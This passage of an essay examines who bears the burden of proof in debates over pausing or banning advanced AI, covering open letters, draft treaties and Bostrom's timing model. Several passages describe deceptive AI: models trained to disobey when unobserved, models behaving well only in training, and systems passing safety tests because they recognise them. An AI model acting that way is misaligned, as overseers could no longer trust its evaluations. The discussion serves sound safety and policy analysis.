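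Decentralists will probably keep the factories and planners will probably keep the limits, so each group ends with the conclusion it started with. The poison example is persuasive because almost nobody wants to poison the water, but people agree much less about AI. People making the later decision would also have years more evidence about how AI behaves, so the right choice for them may not be right today.

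### Transition risks and irreversible outcomes

People who want to keep roughly the present pace can still meet the burden, but a good argument against speeding up or slowing down may not be enough, because it can also support the opposite change. Irreversibility is a strong reason to oppose speeding up, because a faster pace leaves less time to notice a problem before it becomes permanent, but by itself it is also a reason to slow down. Similarly, anyone who opposes slowing down because patients are waiting for cures has a reason to speed up.

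One possible defence of the current pace is that the two considerations are both large and roughly balanced, but this defence requires estimates of each. Another is that changing the pace in either direction is itself risky. A sudden slowdown in one country might push development into another, and a sudden acceleration might overwhelm the people who test new models. These risks can justify leaving the pace alone even if a different one would have been better from the start.

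Bostrom and Ord reply, in the case of school curricula, that the harms of a transition occur once while the benefits last. That reply is weaker here because it assumes that society survives to enjoy the benefits. A faster pace that carried even a small chance of human extinction would risk a permanent loss. A slowdown could also do permanent harm, because people could die before a cure arrives and the powers needed to enforce the slowdown might never be given up.

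## Calls to pause or prohibit advanced AI, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By October 2025 the institute was calling for an open-ended prohibition on superintelligence. Campaigners made several proposals in those years, which differ mainly in what someone would have to prove before development could go ahead, and opponents replied that such proof might never be possible.

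### The open letter of March 2023

The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted companies to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. This confidence had to be well justified, and greater for systems with larger potential effects. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If companies did not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

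The letter put the burden of proof on developers and borrowed its standard, reasonable doubt, from criminal law. Such doubt helps the accused in a criminal trial, but under the letter it would count against the developer. The letter did not specify who would judge whether the doubt was reasonable.

It is also unclear what would have happened if nobody had proved anything after six months. Training could have resumed without the confidence that the signatories demanded, or the pause could have continued. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that governing AI would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it. But it also told critics that rivals would not overtake the companies that paused because six months was too short to catch up, an argument that would not have covered a longer pause.

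The institute's precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules under which most of the research could resume. They could match the level of laboratory containment to how dangerous each kind of experiment seemed. Nobody had an equivalent scheme for AI in 2023, and no leading company paused.

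### Asking developers for evidence

In April 2023 a LessWrong contributor proposed that developers should have to provide evidence that a model was safe, as drug makers do, and that a government body or government-approved reviewer should examine that evidence. Outside evaluators had begun to test new models for dangerous abilities, and some people in the field assumed that a company could release a model if the evaluators found nothing wrong. The contributor thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

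How much this matters depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and evaluators catch 60% of these and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 40 dangerous ones and 900 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. If wrongly permitting a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly restraining it, restraint is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%. The regulator should then hold the model back, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. If the evaluators caught 95% of dangerous models, the chance would be about 0.6% and the company could go ahead.

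*Affirmative safety* (2024) developed the idea into a proposal for regulation. Regulators would list the main risks and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed below these limits. The paper's examples are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Similarly, American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to have an expected rate of core damage below one in 10,000 years.

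These limits are much stricter than the thresholds used so far. In the formula C/(C + L), a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that wrongly permitting a system is about 100,000 times as bad as wrongly restraining it. The limit also differs from a standard of proof, because a regulator would still have to decide how sure it must be that the true risk is below the limit. It would also have to decide what period the limit covers, since 1 in 100,000 per year differs from 1 in 100,000 per model.

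Testing alone could hardly show that a risk is so small. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, a developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, all representative of real use. *Affirmative safety* therefore also asks for evidence about the company, such as its information security and emergency plans, and about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training.

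In one behavioural test, called sandwiching, a novice gives an AI feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether the AI has learned to do the task correctly or only to satisfy the novice. A test of internal workings might give developers 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, some of them trained to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developers would have to find the deceptive models by examining their internals. The paper acknowledged that, as of 2024, research on models' internals had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

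Some planners would also require approval before critical experiments, such as the largest training runs. The LessWrong contributor thought a full system of regulation would need checks before training, and *Affirmative safety* covers development as well as release. Requiring approval this early could catch dangers that arise before a company sells anything. But the evidence would be weaker, because the developer could offer only results from smaller models, a description of its methods and a plan for stopping the experiment if something went wrong. It would make sense to demand some of the evidence at checkpoints during the run, when there is a model to examine.

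### The impossible proof

Commenters on the LessWrong post replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the demand amounted to a ban on AI development. One thought such a rule would make sense if people knew of safe kinds of model and wanted developers to show that they were using one, but in 2023 nobody knew of any. The contributor answered that regulators could accept several kinds of evidence, including a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes decisions, and should err on the side of caution until companies had developed the right tests. The contributor thus conceded much of the objection by accepting that it might be some time before any advanced model passed.

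Another commenter preferred the term "burden of evidence". The commenter expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had spent a certain amount attacking its own model and had found no problems. A company could meet this standard, but the standard is close to the rule that the contributor wanted to replace. The main difference is that the company would have to search for the problems.

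Lawyers use the term *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, for a demand that nobody can meet. The classic example is ownership. To prove that you own a field, you would have to show that the seller owned it, that the previous seller did too, and so on back to the first owner. Roman law solved this by making people owners once they had held property in good faith for long enough, and many modern legal systems have similar rules.

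Courts can also move the burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. Courts can instead change what a party has to prove. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), victims of a cancer caused by asbestos could not show which of several employers had exposed them to the fibres that caused it. The House of Lords let them succeed by proving that each employer had materially increased the risk.

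Before a training run, neither side has proof, so moving the burden only changes which side loses. Two other remedies are more useful. A regulator could ask developers to prove something easier than safety, such as that a model cannot help build a biological weapon. It could also give weight to years of safe use of similar models, much as Roman law gave weight to long possession. Neither remedy would help much with the first superintelligence, because there would be little it could not do and it would have no record of safe use.

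An impossible demand can be reasonable. If nobody can tell whether an experiment will kill everyone, that may be a good reason not to run it. But planners who set a standard that no company can currently meet are proposing a ban, at least for now, and they should defend it as a ban and account for its downsides.

### Belrose's case against a pause

In September 2023 the EA Forum held a week of debate on whether to pause AI. Nora Belrose argued in an essay that the burden of proof lay with advocates of a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. One commenter challenged the others to name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Another suggested CFCs and human cloning.

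Neither example closely resembles a pause on AI, since industry could replace CFCs and few people expected to profit from cloning humans. But a shortage of precedents is weak evidence that a pause would be a mistake, because the leading developers of a technology have rarely warned that it might end civilisation.

Belrose also argued directly that a pause would harm safety research. Researchers learn to make AI safe by trying methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed out that before 2020 they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and argued that their theoretical work achieved little. A commenter replied that the old methods may have failed because the problem is very hard, so their failure does not show that the new ones will work on much more capable systems. Belrose is probably right that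 stronger models make better research subjects, but this helps only while researchers can survive their mistakes.

She was optimistic partly because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly, so she expected it to remove any secret plan to harm people, which would not help the model earn good feedback. The best reply is that having access to the numbers is different from understanding them. A model that behaved well only during training would earn the same feedback as one that always behaved well, so developers would have to find out how it behaves outside training.

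Belrose also objected that lifting a long pause all at once would let companies immediately train far stronger models and leave safety researchers little time to adapt. The computing power that a given sum buys had doubled about every 2.5 years, a rate that produces 16-fold growth in ten years and 256-fold growth in twenty. Governments could instead raise the legal limit on computing power gradually, but Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. She also thought the limit would still rise faster than computing power would have grown without a pause. That is true only if governments let companies catch up with the old trend. They could instead accept a permanent delay and raise the limit no faster than computing power would have grown anyway.

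Finally, Belrose argued that if only some countries paused, others would take the lead, and that if every country paused, the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if a worldwide pause succeeded, and the chance of catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI with human intentions at 1–2%. By those estimates, a successful pause is the much greater danger, but someone who put extinction at 10% and tyranny at 2% would conclude the opposite.

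Her estimate of tyranny deserves as much scepticism as planners' estimates of extinction. An opponent in the debate noted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly contained nuclear weapons without a world government. The treaty is a good precedent for enforcement without tyranny, but four more countries obtained the bomb, and planners believe that even one superintelligence could be disastrous.

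### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett, another participant, was unsure about a short pause but opposed an indefinite one. He estimated a 10–50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might do this openly by law, or by extending a pause they had meant to be brief. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Rules might also permit development in theory but make it impractical, as Barnett thought American rules had done with new nuclear plants.

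Requiring strict proof that an AI is safe makes each of these outcomes more likely. Barnett knew of no way to provide such proof, since a dangerous AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He did not expect companies to meet the standard within six months, and doubted they could do so even in decades. A pause that ends only when they meet it could become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

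He also expected enforcement to become harder every year. Barnett cited an estimate implying that developers might eventually train an AI with human-level abilities using about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Computing power was getting cheaper, and in computer vision, better algorithms had halved the number of operations needed for a given result about every nine months. A government maintaining the pause would have to watch more and more people, and Barnett thought that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He would consider even that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wanted strong evidence first and thought that nobody had supplied it.

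One reply is that governments could slow the fall in cost by restricting chip and algorithm research as well as training. This would also be intrusive, though probably less so than watching everyone with a computer. Another reply is that most people would rather end a pause than live in a police state, so a pause is more likely to collapse than to become tyrannical. This is plausible for democracies, but it does little to reassure planners, because a pause that collapses does not prevent superintelligence.

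Barnett's argument is strongest against a standard of strict proof. If a pause ended once the estimated risk fell below a stated limit, or expired unless legislators renewed it, developers could resume without having to prove the impossible. His argument does not show that planners are wrong to put the burden on developers. Barnett was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems and to compulsory liability insurance.

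### Pauses triggered by tests

Another contributor to the debate proposed a conditional pause. Development would continue until a model reached a set level of danger in standard tests, then stop until the developer showed that the danger would not materialise. One possible trigger was a model that could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help.

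This divides the burden between evaluators, who must first show that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer, who must then show that the ability will not lead to harm. Justice Preston's rule in the Telstra case also shifted the burden only once certain conditions were met, one of which was a threat of serious damage. If the evaluators find nothing, development continues. The contributor expected this approach to draw more support than an immediate pause, because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing and researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came.

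The weakness is that the trigger depends on the tests. If evaluators miss an ability, or a model hides it, the burden of proof never shifts to the developer. The contributor proposed setting the trigger low enough to allow for such errors. A critic added that countries need years to negotiate a treaty, so they would have to start long before any model reached the trigger. The two positions are compatible, because governments could agree in advance on the tests, the trigger and how to enforce the treaty.

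### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets no condition for when the prohibition should begin. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* gives the full text, which is one sentence. Under the statement, governments should lift the prohibition only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right.

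Under the Statement, anyone who wants to build superintelligence would have to persuade most of the relevant scientists, and the prohibition would continue if they failed. This avoids relying on a company's assessment of its own product, but the "broad" agreement required could mean 70% of scientists or 95%, and the signatories did not specify who counts as a scientist. In 2025 the condition was far from met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

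Public buy-in requires consent rather than evidence. Scientists could agree that a system was safe and the public could still refuse it, perhaps out of fear for their jobs. The two conditions may overlap in practice. A poll quoted in a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until somebody had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Many of those opposed might change their minds if scientists agreed that it was safe.

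Barnett's worry applies to the Statement too. Scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody may build, using evidence from weaker ones. If methods that work on weaker systems might fail on superintelligence, careful scientists could withhold their agreement indefinitely. Signatories can reply that a long wait is better than a disaster, but that depends partly on how much is lost by waiting, and the Statement includes no limit on the delay.

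### Tegmark and Ball

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended the prohibition in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate published by the podcast Doom Debates that November. His opponent was Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had worked in the White House.

One difficulty with prohibiting superintelligence is defining it. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a summary of the debate, reports that Tegmark would avoid this by regulating harms. Before going ahead, a company would have to show that its system could not overthrow the government, teach terrorists to make biological weapons or escape human control, and it would have to quantify these risks. Officials would not need to foresee every danger themselves.

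This is easier to apply than the Statement, because a regulator can examine one company's evidence about one system without waiting for a whole profession to agree. It also does not require public buy-in. But it again requires an impossible proof, that a system could never escape control, so much depends on the numbers that regulators would accept.

Despite his opposition, Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he considered some form of superintelligence very likely within twenty years, and he accepted that AI could help people develop biological weapons. He also thought that a democratic government is meant to react to what people want rather than act ahead of them. In the debate, he emphasised experimentation, competition and the practical difficulties of policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He would therefore let development continue by default,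 and people who want restrictions would first have to persuade the public and its representatives that a problem needs a response.

The Statement's supporters could use this argument themselves. If large majorities want a prohibition, a government that imposed one would be reacting to the public. Ball's stronger point is that regulators learn which rules work by seeing how people use a technology. Like other arguments for correcting mistakes afterwards, this is persuasive for harms that people survive, but much less so for a system that escapes control.

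### A draft treaty for a halt

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers had used for some models near the frontier that year. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and smaller ones would not.

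The treaty would use computing power as a proxy for what a model can do, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. It would also presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would then have to prove only the size of the training run, which is far easier than proving its purpose. Such presumptions are a standard legal remedy when something is impossible to prove, and this one favours restraint.

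Developers would bear the burden of proof for runs that need permission. They would have to hand over their code and data for inspection, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The draft contains no standard of proof for the inspectors' decision, so a developer with excellent evidence could be refused because one inspector was unconvinced or because the two governments had quarrelled about something else. Officials could soften this by exempting activities they consider safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, or by presuming that medium-sized runs for such activities should go ahead.

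When force is involved, the burden of proof shifts to the attacking state. Under the treaty, a state could sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort if it had "credible evidence" of a forbidden attempt to build superintelligence. That seems a low standard for an act of war, especially since the treaty would presume that any unauthorised run above the limits had that purpose. Attacks would also have to be necessary and proportionate, and a council would review them afterwards. At first the council would consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself.

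The limits on training would not be enough on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 243 times as many. Barnett had raised this problem, and he thought 10²⁴ operations might eventually suffice for human-level AI. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes AI more capable or its training more efficient, as well as research on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers who had worked in these fields and track their employment.

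Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, but consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts only the risks of restraint, but it is weaker if superintelligence is still far off, because the treaty would create powers to inspect and restrict from its first year.

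The treaty would have no expiry date. The drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are more concrete than those in the Statement, and researchers could produce the record of solved problems, at least on weaker systems.

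Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They defend planning for a longer one by arguing that leaders could end it early if they decided a shorter halt was enough. The voting rules make ending it early harder, because the existing limits stay in place if the council cannot agree on a change. Either the United States or China could therefore prolong the halt even if the other thought that researchers had met every condition. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

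## Bostrom's surgery model: are the stakes lopsided, and which way?

During any halt, people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive today. On that view, he finds that even a high risk of extinction is often worth accepting, but a long delay rarely is.

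### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a sensible person refuses to play. Bostrom prefers to compare the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but will probably die within months. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may soon be available, though the patient could die in the meantime.

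The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so refusing to build superintelligence does not keep everyone safe. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The surgery comparison helps counter status quo bias, because familiar deaths are easy to leave out of the calculation. But the patient stands only for the people alive today. Without superintelligence those people will die, as the patient would without surgery, but humanity will carry on through their descendants. How much that difference matters depends on whether future people count.

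### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let m0 be the share of people who die each year without superintelligence, and m1 the share who die each year after a successful launch. If these rates stay constant, remaining life expectancy is 1/m0 or 1/m1. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after, and p the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives each person q0/m0 quality-adjusted years on average, and launching gives (1 − p)q1/m1. Launching is better when

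p < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy today at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the age of a typical person. He puts it at 1,400 years after a successful launch, assuming medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did not stop ageing, and raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

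This is the earlier threshold C/(C + L) with particular numbers. Wrongly forgoing superintelligence takes 1,360 years of life from each person, and wrongly launching it takes 40, so C is 34 times L. A planner who accepted those numbers would have to show that disaster was almost certain. With a life expectancy of 60 years after launch, C is 20 and L is 40, so wrongly launching is the worse mistake. Which mistake is worse therefore depends on a prediction about medicine for which nobody has direct evidence.

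### When to launch

A patient can also postpone surgery, and developers may be able to make superintelligence safer by waiting. Suppose the risk starts at p0 and falls continuously at a rate k, so that after t years it is p(t) = p0·e^(−kt). If quality of life stays the same, average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p(t))/m1.

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the years afterwards, for those who are still alive at the launch and survive it. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

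p* = (m0 − m1)/(k + m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400, a starting risk of 50% and k = 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 9.5 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of safety work would then cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, but about a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% would die because of the wait. The extra year of ordinary life makes up the difference.

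About 21% of people die during this wait, but someone alive today still has a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. Waiting also raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 900. Some people in the field think the risk is as high as 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives a probability of about 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, though he was not estimating the risk of a launch today.

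In Appendix A of his paper, Bostrom solves the same rule for time:

t* = (1/k)·ln(p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)).

He states safety progress as a percentage per year. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to k = −ln(0.9), or 10.5%. This changes the example slightly, to a launch at 18.6% after 9.4 years. The table applies his formula to other cases.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
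|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls fast, the safety work is soon done, and if it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. With no progress, p* rises to 97%, the same as the launch-or-never threshold. So evidence that nobody can make superintelligence safer is a reason to launch at once, unless the risk is above 97%. This strange conclusion follows from assuming that people alive today have no other way to escape death.

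The model also exaggerates how many people die during the wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. The real figure is 62 million, or about 0.8%, because most people are at an age when few die. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the best moment in the 50% example would come after 20 years, when the risk had fallen to about 6%. But the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait is somewhere between nine and 20 years. By comparison, the drafters of the treaty for a halt thought even five years might reduce the risk substantially.

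### Discounting and quality of life

Many economists discount the future, counting a year of life for less the later it comes. Bostrom adds the discount rate to the denominator of p*, which lowers the acceptable risk. In his tables, a discount rate of 3% a year turns some immediate launches into short waits and lengthens existing waits. The wait in the example grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

Discounting has a far larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%. The 97% threshold is right only for someone who values a year of life ten centuries from now as much as next year.

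Better lives after the launch, by contrast, shorten the wait. If a year then is twice as good as a year now, the example's wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. The wait never falls below about 3.6 years, because once the later life is good enough, what matters is the chance of living to enjoy it, and a little more safety work improves that chance. A large difference in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person does not want to wait for the better life.

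Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom also accounts for this reluctance, by assuming that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics. With twice the quality of life and 3% discounting, this lengthens the example's wait from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

### Fast development, then a short pause

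Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

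Another version adds safety tests. The new system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. A single pass at the outset would lower the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails. This policy resembles the conditional pause from the 2023 debate and has the same weakness, because a system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass far more often than the model assumes.

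To follow the slogan, developers would also have to stop when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest. Bostrom thinks it is relatively safe for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which is shorter than many of the waits in his model.

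Bostrom is more worried about pauses that governments impose, and lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. He also lists two dangers raised in the 2023 debate: AI could leap ahead suddenly once the pause ends, or the pause could never end. He thinks a permanent pause is more likely under a worldwide ban, because no country would still be developing AI.

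These are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Some also depend on details that negotiators could change. He suggests, for example, that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

### A deal in which 97% of people die

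In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics have used this to restate the 97% threshold as a deal in which 97% of people die now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The simple model favours this deal because it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400), but nearly everyone would refuse it.

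Bostrom's best answer is that extra years lose value as life gets longer, but at the rate he uses, this lowers the threshold only to about 93%. One could also object that the deal requires somebody to choose the victims. A fair lottery would avoid that and give each person the same odds as the launch. The deal is better than the launch in one respect, because it would leave 240 million survivors who could rebuild. Anyone who rejects the deal therefore has reason to reject a launch at 97% risk.

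Averages also hide disagreements between groups. In the 50% example, people with ten years left to live would do best with a launch in about four months, while those with 60 years left would do best to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom thinks that policies which give extra weight to the worst off should usually favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. They would favour a later launch if life past 70 added little, because the young would then have the most at stake. He rejects that view of old age and cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

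These differences make it more likely that people will put off a launch forever. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who wants to swim but balks at the cold water, because they think "not today" each time the date arrives. His basic rule avoids this problem. It sets a level of risk, and once the risk has fallen that far, a fresh calculation will give the same answer. But the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then others with the same preference may have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. He is more concerned about an international body with wide discretion. The draft treaty would create such a body, which could produce the indefinite pause that Barnett feared.

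### Other escapes from death

The surgery comparison assumes there is no other treatment. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would be about as bad for them as a ten-year wait is now. But he models this only as a variation and does not estimate how likely it is. A good chance of slower ageing within the next few decades would weaken the case for an early launch, particularly for younger people.

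Yudkowsky and Soares recommend preserving people's brains when they die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, they argue that this gives the dying better odds than a rogue superintelligence would and endangers nobody else. Bostrom has replied that existing methods may preserve brains well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles are formidable. Low uptake is a reason to doubt that brain preservation would save many people, but it is a weak reason for risking everyone's extinction, since those who want to gamble on revival can already do so.

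The model also treats death as the worst outcome and assumes that everyone who survives shares in the benefits. Bostrom notes that the case for launching would be stronger if a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. Critics reply that those survivors might live in servitude or worse, which would weaken the case.

### Häggström on consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey argument, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Häggström's charge is that Bostrom claims humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, then retreats to saying that hurrying makes sense if only existing people matter. Bostrom states this restriction openly, and his subtitle refers to "existing people". But he opens his abstract with the unqualified surgery comparison, so Häggström is probably right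 that people will quote it as general advice.

Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

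This is a serious problem for the surgery comparison because surgeons normally ask the patient first. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. The 2025 poll on superhuman AI suggests a majority might well refuse.

Bostrom has since told critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete guide, but regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and thinks it worth working out what it implies. He adds that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. In the paper, he considers people's concern for their children and grandchildren, and suggests that concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. He is right about government spending, but people can care less about future generations than about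 themselves and still care a great deal whether those generations exist.

### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, people who will exist only if humanity survives also count, so long delays look much better. Bostrom himself argued in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose a civilisation that avoids disaster could last a billion years. Raising its chance of survival by one percentage point then adds an average of 10 million years to its future, far more than the century lost to a hundred-year delay.

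Häggström cites a stronger claim from a paper Bostrom published in 2013, that lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, that is more than a year and a half of deaths. Häggström had warned in a 2016 book that politicians might take this figure literally, so he distrusts such calculations even when they favour caution.

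The timing rule changes too, because individual deaths now matter very little compared with the whole future, and the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the yearly chance of that is h, it is best to launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about h/(k + h). With h at 0.1% and the other numbers as before, that means launching after about 38 years, when the risk has fallen from 50% to 0.9%. The person-affecting rule favored launching after nine years, at a risk of 19%.

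Even partly adopting the impersonal view can change the answer. If people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years in the 50% example, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

Counting future people supports a delay much better than it supports a permanent ban. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it would last about 1,000 years on average, and a safe superintelligence might reduce that risk. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The impersonal case for delay also assumes that safety improves in the meantime, since otherwise waiting only adds other risks.

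### The dispute of November 2026

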